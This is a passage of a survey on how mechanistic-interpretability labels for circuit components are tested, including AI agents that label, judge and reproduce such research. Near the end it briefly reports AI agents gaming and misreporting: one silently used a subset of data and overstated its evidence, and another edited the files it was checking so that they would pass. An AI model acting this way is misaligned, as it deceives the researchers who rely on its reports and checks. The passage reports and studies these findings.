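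- Minimality: removing any connection should do more harm than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from Tracr, so their correct structure was known. The others were for induction, the IOI task, completing Python documentation ("docstrings"), and choosing a later year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19".

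| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

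A circuit that fails the equivalence test may still perform almost as well as the model. The test counts how often the circuit does better or worse than the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that was slightly worse on every prompt would fail. The passes on equivalence and independence are also limited evidence, because a circuit passes when the data don't reveal a problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests would miss one.

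They also ran easier tests, which the circuits mostly passed. The IOI circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so it is not an arbitrary collection of parts. Strangely, when the researchers substituted activations from altered prompts, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This didn't happen under zero ablation. They concluded that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage its removal causes.

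### When other components compensate

Ablation can also understate what a component does if others compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar behaviour in models recalling facts, where ablating one attention layer makes another contribute more.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much the rest of a model compensates when an individual head is ablated. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.5. The rest of the model has made up the other 1.5. On a million tokens of ordinary text, Pythia-1B partly compensated for the loss of many individual heads in its later layers, though ablating them still had a small but noticeable effect.

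Self-repair, in which other heads compensate for those knocked out, can make a sensible definition exclude the heads it was written for. The invented rule for name movers required a 10% drop in the logit difference, but knocking out all three of GPT-2 small's name movers lowered it by only 5%. The test would need to measure what a head writes directly to the output, or freeze the heads that might compensate.

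Redundancy may also help explain why repeated searches find different circuits. If either of two routes is enough, ACDC can remove one and keep the other, and a small change in the prompts could change which one it keeps. The evidence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* fits this account but doesn't prove it, since an unstable search could produce much of the same variation. The paper recommends running at least three searches and keeping the connections that most of them find.

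### Asking papers to state their assumptions

Economists who make causal claims normally state the assumptions under which their data support those claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. They think researchers should state in the abstract whether a paper makes a causal claim and how it supports that claim. Researchers should then list their assumptions in a numbered section, test each core assumption or say what evidence would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

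The analysis of the IOI circuit assumes that the circuit contains every route by which the model solves the task, that patching doesn't activate a normally dormant route, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour that matters. A high faithfulness score doesn't establish any of these assumptions.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating the two, and three more did so partially. In a second audit, of 30 papers, two coders found no dedicated sections. Between 19 and 26 of those papers treated a score as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

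The audits are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. The coders in the larger audit saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they couldn't see whether the main text had a section on assumptions. They also agreed poorly about how much each paper disclosed, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

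Some of the coding is debatable too. The smaller audit records no attempt to falsify the IOI study's assumptions. But Wang and colleagues tested the first assumption on the list when their completeness search exposed gaps in their circuit, although they didn't describe the search that way.

The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. If the IOI study had stated that its circuit should contain every route, readers would have seen at once that its own completeness results contradicted that claim. Such disclosure wouldn't reduce the number of explanations that fit, but it would show which further test might rule some of them out.

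### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation does not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If an account of a network predicts its behaviour and lets people change that behaviour reliably, it may not matter that another account does so as well.

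Makelov and colleagues warned that patching part of a model's activations can have the intended effect by activating a dormant pathway, in which case the explanation misdescribes how the model normally operates. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, defending distributed alignment search, replied in part that its explanations still allow prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues think that being clear about the goal resolves the dispute, since an explanation can be good for steering a model and still be wrong about how the model works when nobody intervenes.

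This reply works well for the two labels for N4, since "N1 or N2" and "copies N1" lead to the same predictions whenever the network runs normally. It works less well for "copies names" and "copies capitalised words". Either label would help predict answers to IOI prompts, but someone who relied on the wrong one would make mistakes with company names.

Others would judge an interpretation entirely by what people can do with it and worry less about whether its label is right. Shlegeris's proposal to look for inputs that fool the model is one example. Researchers have also tested whether sparse autoencoder features help remove knowledge from a model or build more robust classifiers. *Evaluating Explanations* treats this usefulness as one of several virtues, because an explanation that works outside the problem it was made for is more likely to be true.

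That paper starts from a case where two teams had studied the same model, trained on an algorithmic task, and produced explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. To choose between such rivals, it borrows criteria from the philosophy of science and gives most of them formulas. Accuracy is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true. Fruitfulness is the same probability for data that were not available when someone devised the explanation. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small edit would improve the balance between its accuracy and its complexity:

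log(accuracy) − complexity

By this standard, "N1 or N2" is a poor label for N4, because "copies N1" is simpler and just as accurate. But the formula can't settle the labels for N1 and N2. One of them is on unless both inputs are 1, and the other is on only if both are 0, but the two ways of assigning these roles are mirror images, so they are equally accurate and complex. Méloux and colleagues likewise report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that anyone should reject a completely different account just because it needs one more neuron.

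*Evaluating Explanations* lists three definitions of simplicity: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These definitions can rank the same explanations differently, and the paper says it is an open question which one is right for interpretability.

The length of a description also depends on the vocabulary used to write it. In Python, checking whether a word is capitalised takes one short test, while checking whether it is a name requires a list of names. In English, "copies names" is shorter than "copies capitalised words". A computer can measure length in either vocabulary, but it can't determine which vocabulary is right.

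Choosing a label by virtues such as simplicity therefore requires the most judgement. People have to pick a measure of simplicity and decide how much accuracy to give up for it, and those decisions can determine which label they select. Judging labels by usefulness still requires people to choose a task and the level of performance they need, but a program can then score the labels. However, several labels may pass, and the scores give no reason to prefer one of them.

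## Giving the labelling and the judging to AI systems

A program can score a proposed label, but the proposals have mostly come from experts. Language models can now propose labels too, as Claude did when it wrote attention programs for Hayes and colleagues. Automating labelling involves three separate jobs: proposing a label, testing it, and deciding whether two labels mean the same thing.

When an AI system writes labels in its own words, researchers have to compare them with existing labels. For example, one AI agent described L9H9 in GPT-2 small as a "human recipient identification" mechanism, while Wang and colleagues had called the same head a name mover. Ablation cannot settle whether the two labels agree, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge.

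### Networks with known answers

Checking an AI system's labels is easier if the labelled network follows a known program. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a language for writing such programs. RASP's operations match what a transformer can do. Some act on each position separately, like an MLP. To move information between positions, a program uses `select` to choose which positions each one reads from and `aggregate` to average the values there. Together, these two correspond to an attention head.

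This program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the last position, `prevs` selects all four tokens, and the average of 1, 0, 0 and 1 is 1/2.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. In the compiled version of the program above, an MLP computes `is_x` and a later attention head computes `frac_prevs`, so anyone can read the correct labels from the source code.

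Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones, however. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of their weights and activations are zero. They therefore trained 86 new networks to follow known programs. These networks are called semi-synthetic because the program is chosen in advance but the weights come from training. Each variable in the program has an assigned component, and training rewards the network for three things:

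- giving the right answer on ordinary inputs;
- giving the same answer as the program after the same interchange intervention on both;
- keeping its answer when a component outside the circuit gets its activation from another input.

The last requirement is needed because the effects of other nodes can cancel out. Suppose one node should compute 3x + 2, but two others add x and −x to the output. These cancel, so swapping the main node gives the right result, even though swapping only one of the other two would change the output.

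Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until they passed both kinds of swap on every validation input. The answer key therefore has the same limit as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which can't distinguish between programs that predict the same answer after every swap. The key is still much more reliable than one based on an expert's reading of attention patterns.

### 163 components and five tags

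Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, turned 84 of these networks into a test of labelling, AgenticInterpBench. They traced each of the 163 components in the circuits to the part of the program it implements, then wrote a short description and assigned one of five tags:

| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
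|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a property, such as "this token is x" | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention | 32 |
| Router | Moves content from one position to another | Attention | 11 |

Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), receives the circuit and five examples of the network's inputs and outputs. It takes one component at a time:

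1. Write and run code to observe the component.
2. Propose what it does, without seeing the list of tags.
3. Design and run an intervention, then decide whether the result supports the proposal. If it doesn't, try again, with a limit of three proposals.

After going through every component, the agent picks the tags, writes the descriptions and infers the task.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, HyVE handled the MLP in the "x" program well. It found that the MLP's output for "x" was far from its outputs for other tokens, which were close together, and proposed that the MLP detects "x". It then swapped the output for an "x" with the output for another token, which produced about 97% of the effect of a complete switch.

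These are the scores for four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because the agent knows whether a component is an MLP or an attention head, and each tag applies to only one of those types. Labelling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would be correct for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Qwen scores barely above that baseline, and the best model scores 15 points above it.

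A description requires more detail than a tag, and a partly correct one earns half a point. Claude, for example, correctly tagged the head in the "x" program as an aggregator, but described it as attending more to "x" tokens than to others. The head has to attend evenly. On "x a c x", four equal weights give the correct fraction, 0.5, while weights of 0.4 on each "x" and 0.1 on each other token would give 0.8.

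The task scores partly measure how well the language model can guess a rule from five input-output examples. HyVE instructs the model to rely on the examples if they conflict with the mechanisms it has found, so a model that is good at guessing can score well without understanding the circuit.

### Proposals are better than tests

One of Khan and colleagues also rated the agent's intermediate steps on 17 components. For the three proprietary models, 94% of hypotheses followed fully from the agent's own observations. The planned experiments were weaker. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means the experiment fully tests the hypothesis, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71.

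GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments often left part of the hypothesis untested. One plan was to ablate the head in the "x" program and see whether the answers got worse. That would show whether the head matters, but not whether it attends evenly or favours "x".

Testing improved the labels somewhat. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, Claude's tag accuracy fell from 79% to 73% and Gemini's from 76% to 69%. GPT-5.4's description score hardly changed. Most of each model's score evidently comes from its first guess.

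Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did, but it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the network, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. A score based on the final answer gives a lucky or well-informed guess the same credit as a tested label.

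### An arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark's circuits have fewer than two components on average, so Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that Mamidanna and colleagues had found in an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B. The model uses this circuit to answer prompts such as "12+30+45=". Khan and colleagues chose ten components and worked out reference labels for them by ablation and patching on 99 prompts that the model answers correctly.

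Five attention heads carry the three numbers, A, B and C, to the last position:

| Head | Reference label | Accuracy before and after ablating it |
|---|---|---|
| L16H21 | Moves A | 100% → 19% |
| L15H13 | Moves B | 100% → 37% |
| L15H3 | Moves C | 100% → 75% |
| L15H31 | Backup for C | 100% → 98%, or 75% → 41% without L15H3 |
| L16H1 | Second backup for C | 41% → 12% without L15H3 and L15H31 |

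Another four components are decoys. Ablating them one at a time makes almost no difference, even though the logit lens, a technique that reads a component's output directly as scores for the next token, suggests that they write the answer.

Three people rated the agents' descriptions:

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
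| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best description score on the benchmark but the worst here, partly because it often treated a suggestive pattern as a cause. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but the reversal is a reason not to choose an agent by its benchmark score alone.

Claude's work on L16H1 shows how validation can improve a label. Claude first proposed that the head was the main route for C, but ablating it had no effect, so Claude relabelled it a backup. It then ablated L16H1 together with the other two C heads, and accuracy fell further, as expected if L16H1 was a backup. Many human-written labels have less evidence behind them. However, experts again produced the reference labels by choosing experiments and interpreting the results, because Llama has no source program to consult.

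### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues asked whether an agent could reproduce labels that human researchers had already published. They chose six analyses:

- the IOI task in GPT-2 small;
- the IOI task in Pythia-160M;
- choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small;
- completing three-letter acronyms, in GPT-2 small;
- questions about coloured objects, in GPT-2 medium;
- remembering which object is in which box, in LLaMA-7B.

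Their agent used Claude Opus 4.1. For each component, it could look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens and patch activations, including on prompts it had written. It averaged 14 tool calls per component. A simpler one-shot system gave the same model a fixed set of results and prompted it for a label straight away. In both systems, Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions.

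GPT-5 judged each machine-written explanation by matching it to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The explanation counted as correct if GPT-5 chose the right description. This multiple-choice test is easier with fewer options. The later-year circuit has only two published groups, so a judge choosing at random would be right half the time.

Both systems came fairly close to the published labels, but neither matched them consistently. The agent could design its own experiments, yet it did about as well as the one-shot system. Haklay and colleagues then examined what this comparison had measured.

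### Errors in the answer key

Some disagreements arose because the published labels were doubtful. For example, L2H6 in Pythia-160M, the "previous-token head", fitted its label on only 42% of general texts. Haklay and colleagues ran that check because the agent's own experiments hadn't consistently shown the published pattern. The published label came from IOI prompts, so it may still be correct for those prompts. But a system that reported the inconsistency would have lost marks.

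The problem is larger in the LLaMA-7B circuit, where 40 heads are labelled "value fetchers", meaning that they should attend to the object in the box the prompt asks about and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues checked all 40 on 500 prompts. Only 12 gave the correct object the most attention on more than half of the prompts, and the share ranged from 90% for L15H5 to 2% for L14H13. When they applied the logit lens to L24H5, the top prediction was one of the wrong objects in 66% of cases.

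Some of these heads may still help in other ways, and a group label can be useful even if it fits some members better than others. But when an AI system is scored, the published label counts as the right answer for all 40 heads.

### A model that already knows the circuit

The language models had also been trained on the literature. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit, without giving it experimental results or web access, it correctly listed the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads and the four induction heads. It made a few mistakes, such as adding L1H4 and L2H2 to the duplicate-token heads. GPT-5 also recalled parts of the circuit, so both the system under test and its judge had some prior information about the answers.

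This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. One of its one-shot explanations of L9H9 did mention a "name mover" pattern. Its labels also weren't perfect, despite what it could recite.

A model can also guess well without having memorised anything. Claude said it didn't recognise the LLaMA-7B circuit, but there are few sensible ways to find an object in a box, and from a single example prompt it sketched an algorithm much like the published one.

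To see how far the labels depended on evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the IOI task:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Both systems did much worse when α was above 0.7, so they weren't simply reciting the circuit from memory. At lower levels, their scores barely changed. That could mean that they filled the gaps from memory, but the pattern may also have still been visible in the data. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.8 of its attention, and shuffling moves that weight to "store". When α is 0.6, "Mary" keeps about a third of the attention and "store" gets about half, which is misleading on a single prompt. Over ten prompts, however, a careful reader could still find the pattern, because the shuffled weight lands in a different place each time while the real weight stays on the correct name.

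A sharper test would give the system real results from the wrong head. If it received L5H5's results under the name L9H9 and still answered "name mover", the label would have come from memory. Khan and colleagues avoid most of the problem by using networks with no published analysis. For Llama, they chose a circuit published after the stated training cutoffs of their proprietary models.

### Scoring groups without a judge

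The swap measure of Haklay and colleagues needs neither published labels nor a judge, because it assumes only that heads doing the same job should be interchangeable. The distance between two heads averages the effects of swapping their QK circuits and their OV circuits:

distance = ½ × (√JSD for the QK swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it compares the model's next-token predictions before and after a swap, and it is 0 if they are identical. If the QK swap gives a JSD of 0.04 and the OV swap gives 0.16, the square roots are 0.2 and 0.4, and the distance is their average, 0.3.

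They then scored each way of grouping the heads with a standard measure called the silhouette score. For one head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 scores 0.5, and a head that is closer to another group than to its own gets a negative score. The table shows the average over all heads:

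| Circuit | Expert groups | Random groups | Agent: mean (best run) | One-shot: mean (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | −0.24 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.18 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | −0.28 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Objects in boxes | 0.17 | −0.24 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

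The expert groups always scored higher than random ones, which is some evidence that they reflect real similarities. But the best expert score is only 0.21 on a scale that goes up to 1, and the coloured-object groups are barely coherent. In three of the circuits, the best machine grouping scored higher than the experts'.

In four circuits, groupings with better scores also tended to agree more with the experts, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74. In Pythia-160M the correlation was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Either the swap measure works poorly there or the expert groups are a poor standard, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which. The published grouping is hard to test because it divides 14 heads into seven groups, four of which contain a single head. A single head has no other head in its group to be compared with, and its silhouette score is zero by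 convention.

The distances can mislead in two ways. Two heads that do nothing on the test prompts can swap weights without effect, so they will look alike. Two heads in different layers might do the same job but read from different directions in the residual stream. Swapping them would then do damage, so they would look different.

The measure's main limitation is that it tests only whether heads belong together, not what they do. Like the original scores for the IOI circuit, it would stay the same if the names of two groups were swapped, so each name still needs a separate test.

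### What a machine judge takes from people

Khan and colleagues checked their judges more thoroughly. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored every answer, and the lower score counted. Two people then scored a sample of the same answers without knowing which model had written them. The table gives their agreement as a kappa, where 1 is perfect:

| What they judged | Between the two people | Between people and machine judges |
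|---|---|---|
| Whether a component description matches the reference | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Whether a task description matches the reference | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Whether an experiment tests the hypothesis | 0.37 | 0.44 |

A language model can apparently judge nearly as consistently as a person whether two descriptions match. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations of a different kind of component, the specialised sub-networks in the model gpt-oss-20b. On 150 examples, a language model agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

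Judging an experiment is harder, and people disagreed with each other on this too, so Khan and colleagues left that score out of their official results. A machine judge can't fix this by imitating people more closely, because people don't agree on the right verdict.

Choosing an AI judge for its high agreement with people can also be a problem when the people disagree with each other. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same answers to Thai bar-exam questions. They all agreed closely where the rules prescribed how to grade, but elsewhere the examiners split between two reasonable readings, and the language models overwhelmingly adopted the majority's. Choosing a judge for its agreement with the examiners would build the majority's reading into every later grade.

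The same could easily happen with borderline labels. Suppose two of three experts would accept L5H8 as an induction head and one wouldn't. A machine judge chosen to agree with them might accept it every time, and the result would look more objective than the experts' disagreement warrants. Machine judges save a great deal of labour and make verdicts more uniform, but the standard they apply still comes from people. That matters less in AgenticInterpBench because its reference answers come from programs, whereas those in Haklay and colleagues' comparison were expert labels.

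One alternative is to write labels in a form that a computer can compare. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats two networks as having the same interpretation if one compiled program is a causal abstraction of both, so no judge has to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing. A computer could also compare two labels written as programs by running them on the same inputs, although someone would still have to write the programs and choose inputs on which their outputs might differ.

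Another approach is to score an explanation by what it predicts. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026), Anthropic asks whether a specific edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, then makes the edit and checks, rather than treating written explanations as ground truth. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted these outcomes no better with interpretability tools than without them. The test concerns behaviour rather than the labels of individual heads, but the label "name mover" could be tested in a similar way, by predicting whether the head would still copy the second name if it were changed to a company's name.

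### Results with newer models

Newer models should make fewer coding errors than GPT-5.4 did in HyVE. It is less clear whether they are better at testing labels, and most of the evidence is about sparse autoencoder features rather than attention heads.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) found that letting a model revise its labels helps, unlike the extra autonomy in Haklay and colleagues' study. On a set of seven measures, a revised label beat the first attempt for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. This comparison favours revision because the first attempt is compared with several revised versions at once. If there were three revised versions and all four labels were equally good, a revised one would still score best 75% of the time.

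*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The task runs in the opposite direction, from a name to a component. Given a concept such as "Portuguese", the agent has to find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 in the model Gemma-2-9B. The agent writes its own test sentences, which might include English sentences about Portuguese to rule out features that respond to the topic rather than the language.

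The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for picking features that separate the concept from similar text, close to the experts' 98.9. The gap was larger on a causal test, which amplifies the feature and measures how far the model's output shifts towards the concept. There the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8. Part of that gap may be because some of the experts' features were public presets for steering a model's output.

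These agents were good at designing comparisons but often misread the resulting measurements. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about agents that check and rerun such research, Chenhao Tan (2025) had already argued that the bottleneck had shifted from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them.

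## Reproducing the label in another laboratory or model

A label is more credible if a second team arrives at it independently. But researchers use "reproduced" to describe several kinds of check, some of which hardly test the label.

### Four levels of reproduction

| Level | What the second team does | What the first team has to share |
|---|---|---|
| Same numbers | Reruns the analysis | Code, model weights, prompts, random seeds and software versions |
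| Same circuit | Searches for the components itself | The model, the task and the rule for scoring circuits, but not the list of heads |
| Same label, blind | Works out what given components do | The model and the components, but not their names |
| Same label in another model | Looks for components that fit the label elsewhere | A definition that doesn't depend on layer numbers, one tokenizer or other details of the first model |

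A rerun can reproduce every number even when the label is wrong. A fresh search for the circuit tests the localisation claim. For instance, *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes software that runs six search algorithms on the IOI task and compares the heads they find with the published classes, without testing whether the names of those classes are correct.

Blind labelling is the most direct test of a label. Looking for the same label in another model also tests how well the definition is written, but a failure is ambiguous because the label might be wrong or the second model might do the task differently.

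### Agents that rerun papers

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads a piece of interpretability research and also runs its code. They tried it on 30 projects: ten replications of published work by an AI research agent, ten attempts by such an agent at open-ended questions, and ten code repositories written by people. It works through a list of yes-or-no checks:

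- Coherence: the code follows the plan, and the results support the conclusions.
- Reproducibility: the code runs, and an independent rerun gives the same results.
- Generalisability: the findings hold for another model or new data, and the method works on a related task.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Some of these failures were minor, such as repeated blocks of code, but others affected the results. In a study of how GPT-2 completes acronyms, the research agent calculated a correlation of 0.66 from only the first 20 examples without saying so. The full dataset gave 0.72. In an attempt to replicate the IOI analysis, the agent concluded that its evidence strongly supported the hypothesis, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, which means it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit on average. Bai and colleagues suspect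 that the agent was repeating what it remembered from the literature.

Human reviewers found 87 failures in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 others. It usually took under an hour, while the reviewers took 2.2 hours on average. It agreed with them on over 80% of checks, but versions that couldn't run code agreed on only about 45%. Each project had a single human reviewer, who was also one of the paper's authors, so the agreement figure is uncertain. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass.

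The generalisability checks matter most for functional labels, but they were sometimes shallow. The agent might check only that early layers play a similar role in another model, which the human reviewers considered insufficient.

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that receives even less material. It was given the main claim from each of 16 recent papers, without the papers or their code, and had to design its own experiments. Human experts scored it 87% for its use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for execution and 87% for analysis, about 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code. These scores rate the quality of the experiments, not the share of claims that held up. The system also isn't blind to the label, because a claim such as "these heads copy names" already contains it.

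### One task, 15,840 analyses

Two competent analysts can run the same software correctly and get different circuits because they choose different settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured the size of this effect for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Each option he tested came from published software, and he fixed his analysis plan before the main run.

The plan had 18,480 combinations of settings. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the required score. The comparison therefore covers 7,561 circuits.

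A short program then turned each circuit into a statement of its main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed), giving nine possible statements. Mahale counted how often two settings gave different statements. For example, if six out of ten settings gave "early" and four gave "late", 24 of the 45 pairs would disagree, or 53%.

The actual rate was 73.2%, whereas nine equally common statements would give about 89%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the circuits. The next most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5% and contradicts the first about both the layers and the sparsity.

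Making every analyst use the same option for one choice helped less than one might hope:

| Choice held fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Score used to evaluate circuits | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Required score | 70.7% |
| Source of the swapped-in activations | 70.9% |
| Prompt format | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Comparing only circuits of equal size had a larger effect, reducing the disagreement rate to 27.5%. But analysts don't choose the size directly, since it follows from their other choices. The 27.5% also averages very different cases. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections all gave the same statement within each size, while at every smaller size between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed about the layers. Random circuits matched for size disagreed more, at 42.3% overall, so the searches did find some real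 structure.

These statements give only a rough location, which is much less information than a label like "name mover" gives. Two analysts could disagree about early and late layers even if both their circuits include L9H9 and both call it a name mover, or agree on "late layers" but disagree about what the heads there do. The 73.2% therefore doesn't estimate how often analysts would choose different labels.

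Circuits that share few connections might not even work differently, since Pythia's copying circuits had few connections in common but did almost the same thing (phantom specialisation). Mahale tested for this by checking whether pairs of his circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, almost exactly the agreement expected by chance from their accuracies (kappa = 0.015). He concludes that his circuits aren't interchangeable.

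That conclusion is reasonable for the collection as a whole, but many of its circuits are poor. The smallest have ten connections and get about half the prompts right, the same as guessing between the two names, so nobody would publish one as an explanation. The largest are right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on whether they fail on the same few prompts. The Pythia study varied only the prompts, while Mahale also varied the search, the ablation and the scoring. Both findings can be correct, and a comparison limited to accurate circuits would better show whether the analysts had found one mechanism or several.

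Mahale's study covers one model and one task. He had planned a repeat on Pythia-160M but had not run it by August 2026.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

In one case, two teams studied the same kind of network and gave its algorithm different names. The network learns to combine permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. It receives two permutations and must output the single permutation that gives the same result as doing one after the other. There are 120 permutations of five objects, and together they form a mathematical group called S5.

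Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and reads off the answer. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that the network works by elimination. For example, they say, a neuron responds when the combined reordering does not send object 2 to place 4, and then raises the scores of all the answers that also don't send object 2 to place 4. They call this coset concentration, after the sets of reorderings (cosets) that such a neuron treats alike.

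Each team had found a real pattern in the weights. Stander and colleagues had also run causal interventions, but these couldn't show which algorithm the network used. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network that could not be using the elimination algorithm and got similar results.

Wu and colleagues proposed a third account that explains both patterns. The matrix for each reordering only shuffles a small set of points among themselves. In a typical case, these are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, one for each object. A neuron's weights follow the matrices because the matrices move the points. The neuron can't distinguish two reorderings that send its point to the same place, which produces the pattern behind the elimination account.

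The new account also explained why the networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another kind of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of points, including each point paired with itself. The common kind can use five points and so needs at least 25 neurons, while the rare kind needs ten points and 100 neurons.

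To judge the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. For each proof, a program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin between the correct answer's score and the next highest. It then calculates the most that this margin could differ in the real network. If the margin is 10 and could differ by at most 7, the real network must also be right. If it could differ by 12, the proof fails for that input.

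They trained 100 networks from different random starting points:

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Elimination account | 0% | – |
| Shuffled-points account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Shuffled-points account, only the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | – |

The 55 networks that fit the account had an average guarantee of 91.7%, which produces the whole 50.4% average across all 100 networks (0.55 × 91.7% = 50.4%). The guarantees for the other 45 were therefore close to zero. When the researchers inspected those 45, they found that the neurons did not match the account, for instance because some of the required pairs were missing. All 100 networks had the same architecture and task, so an explanation that is right for one training run can be wrong for the next.

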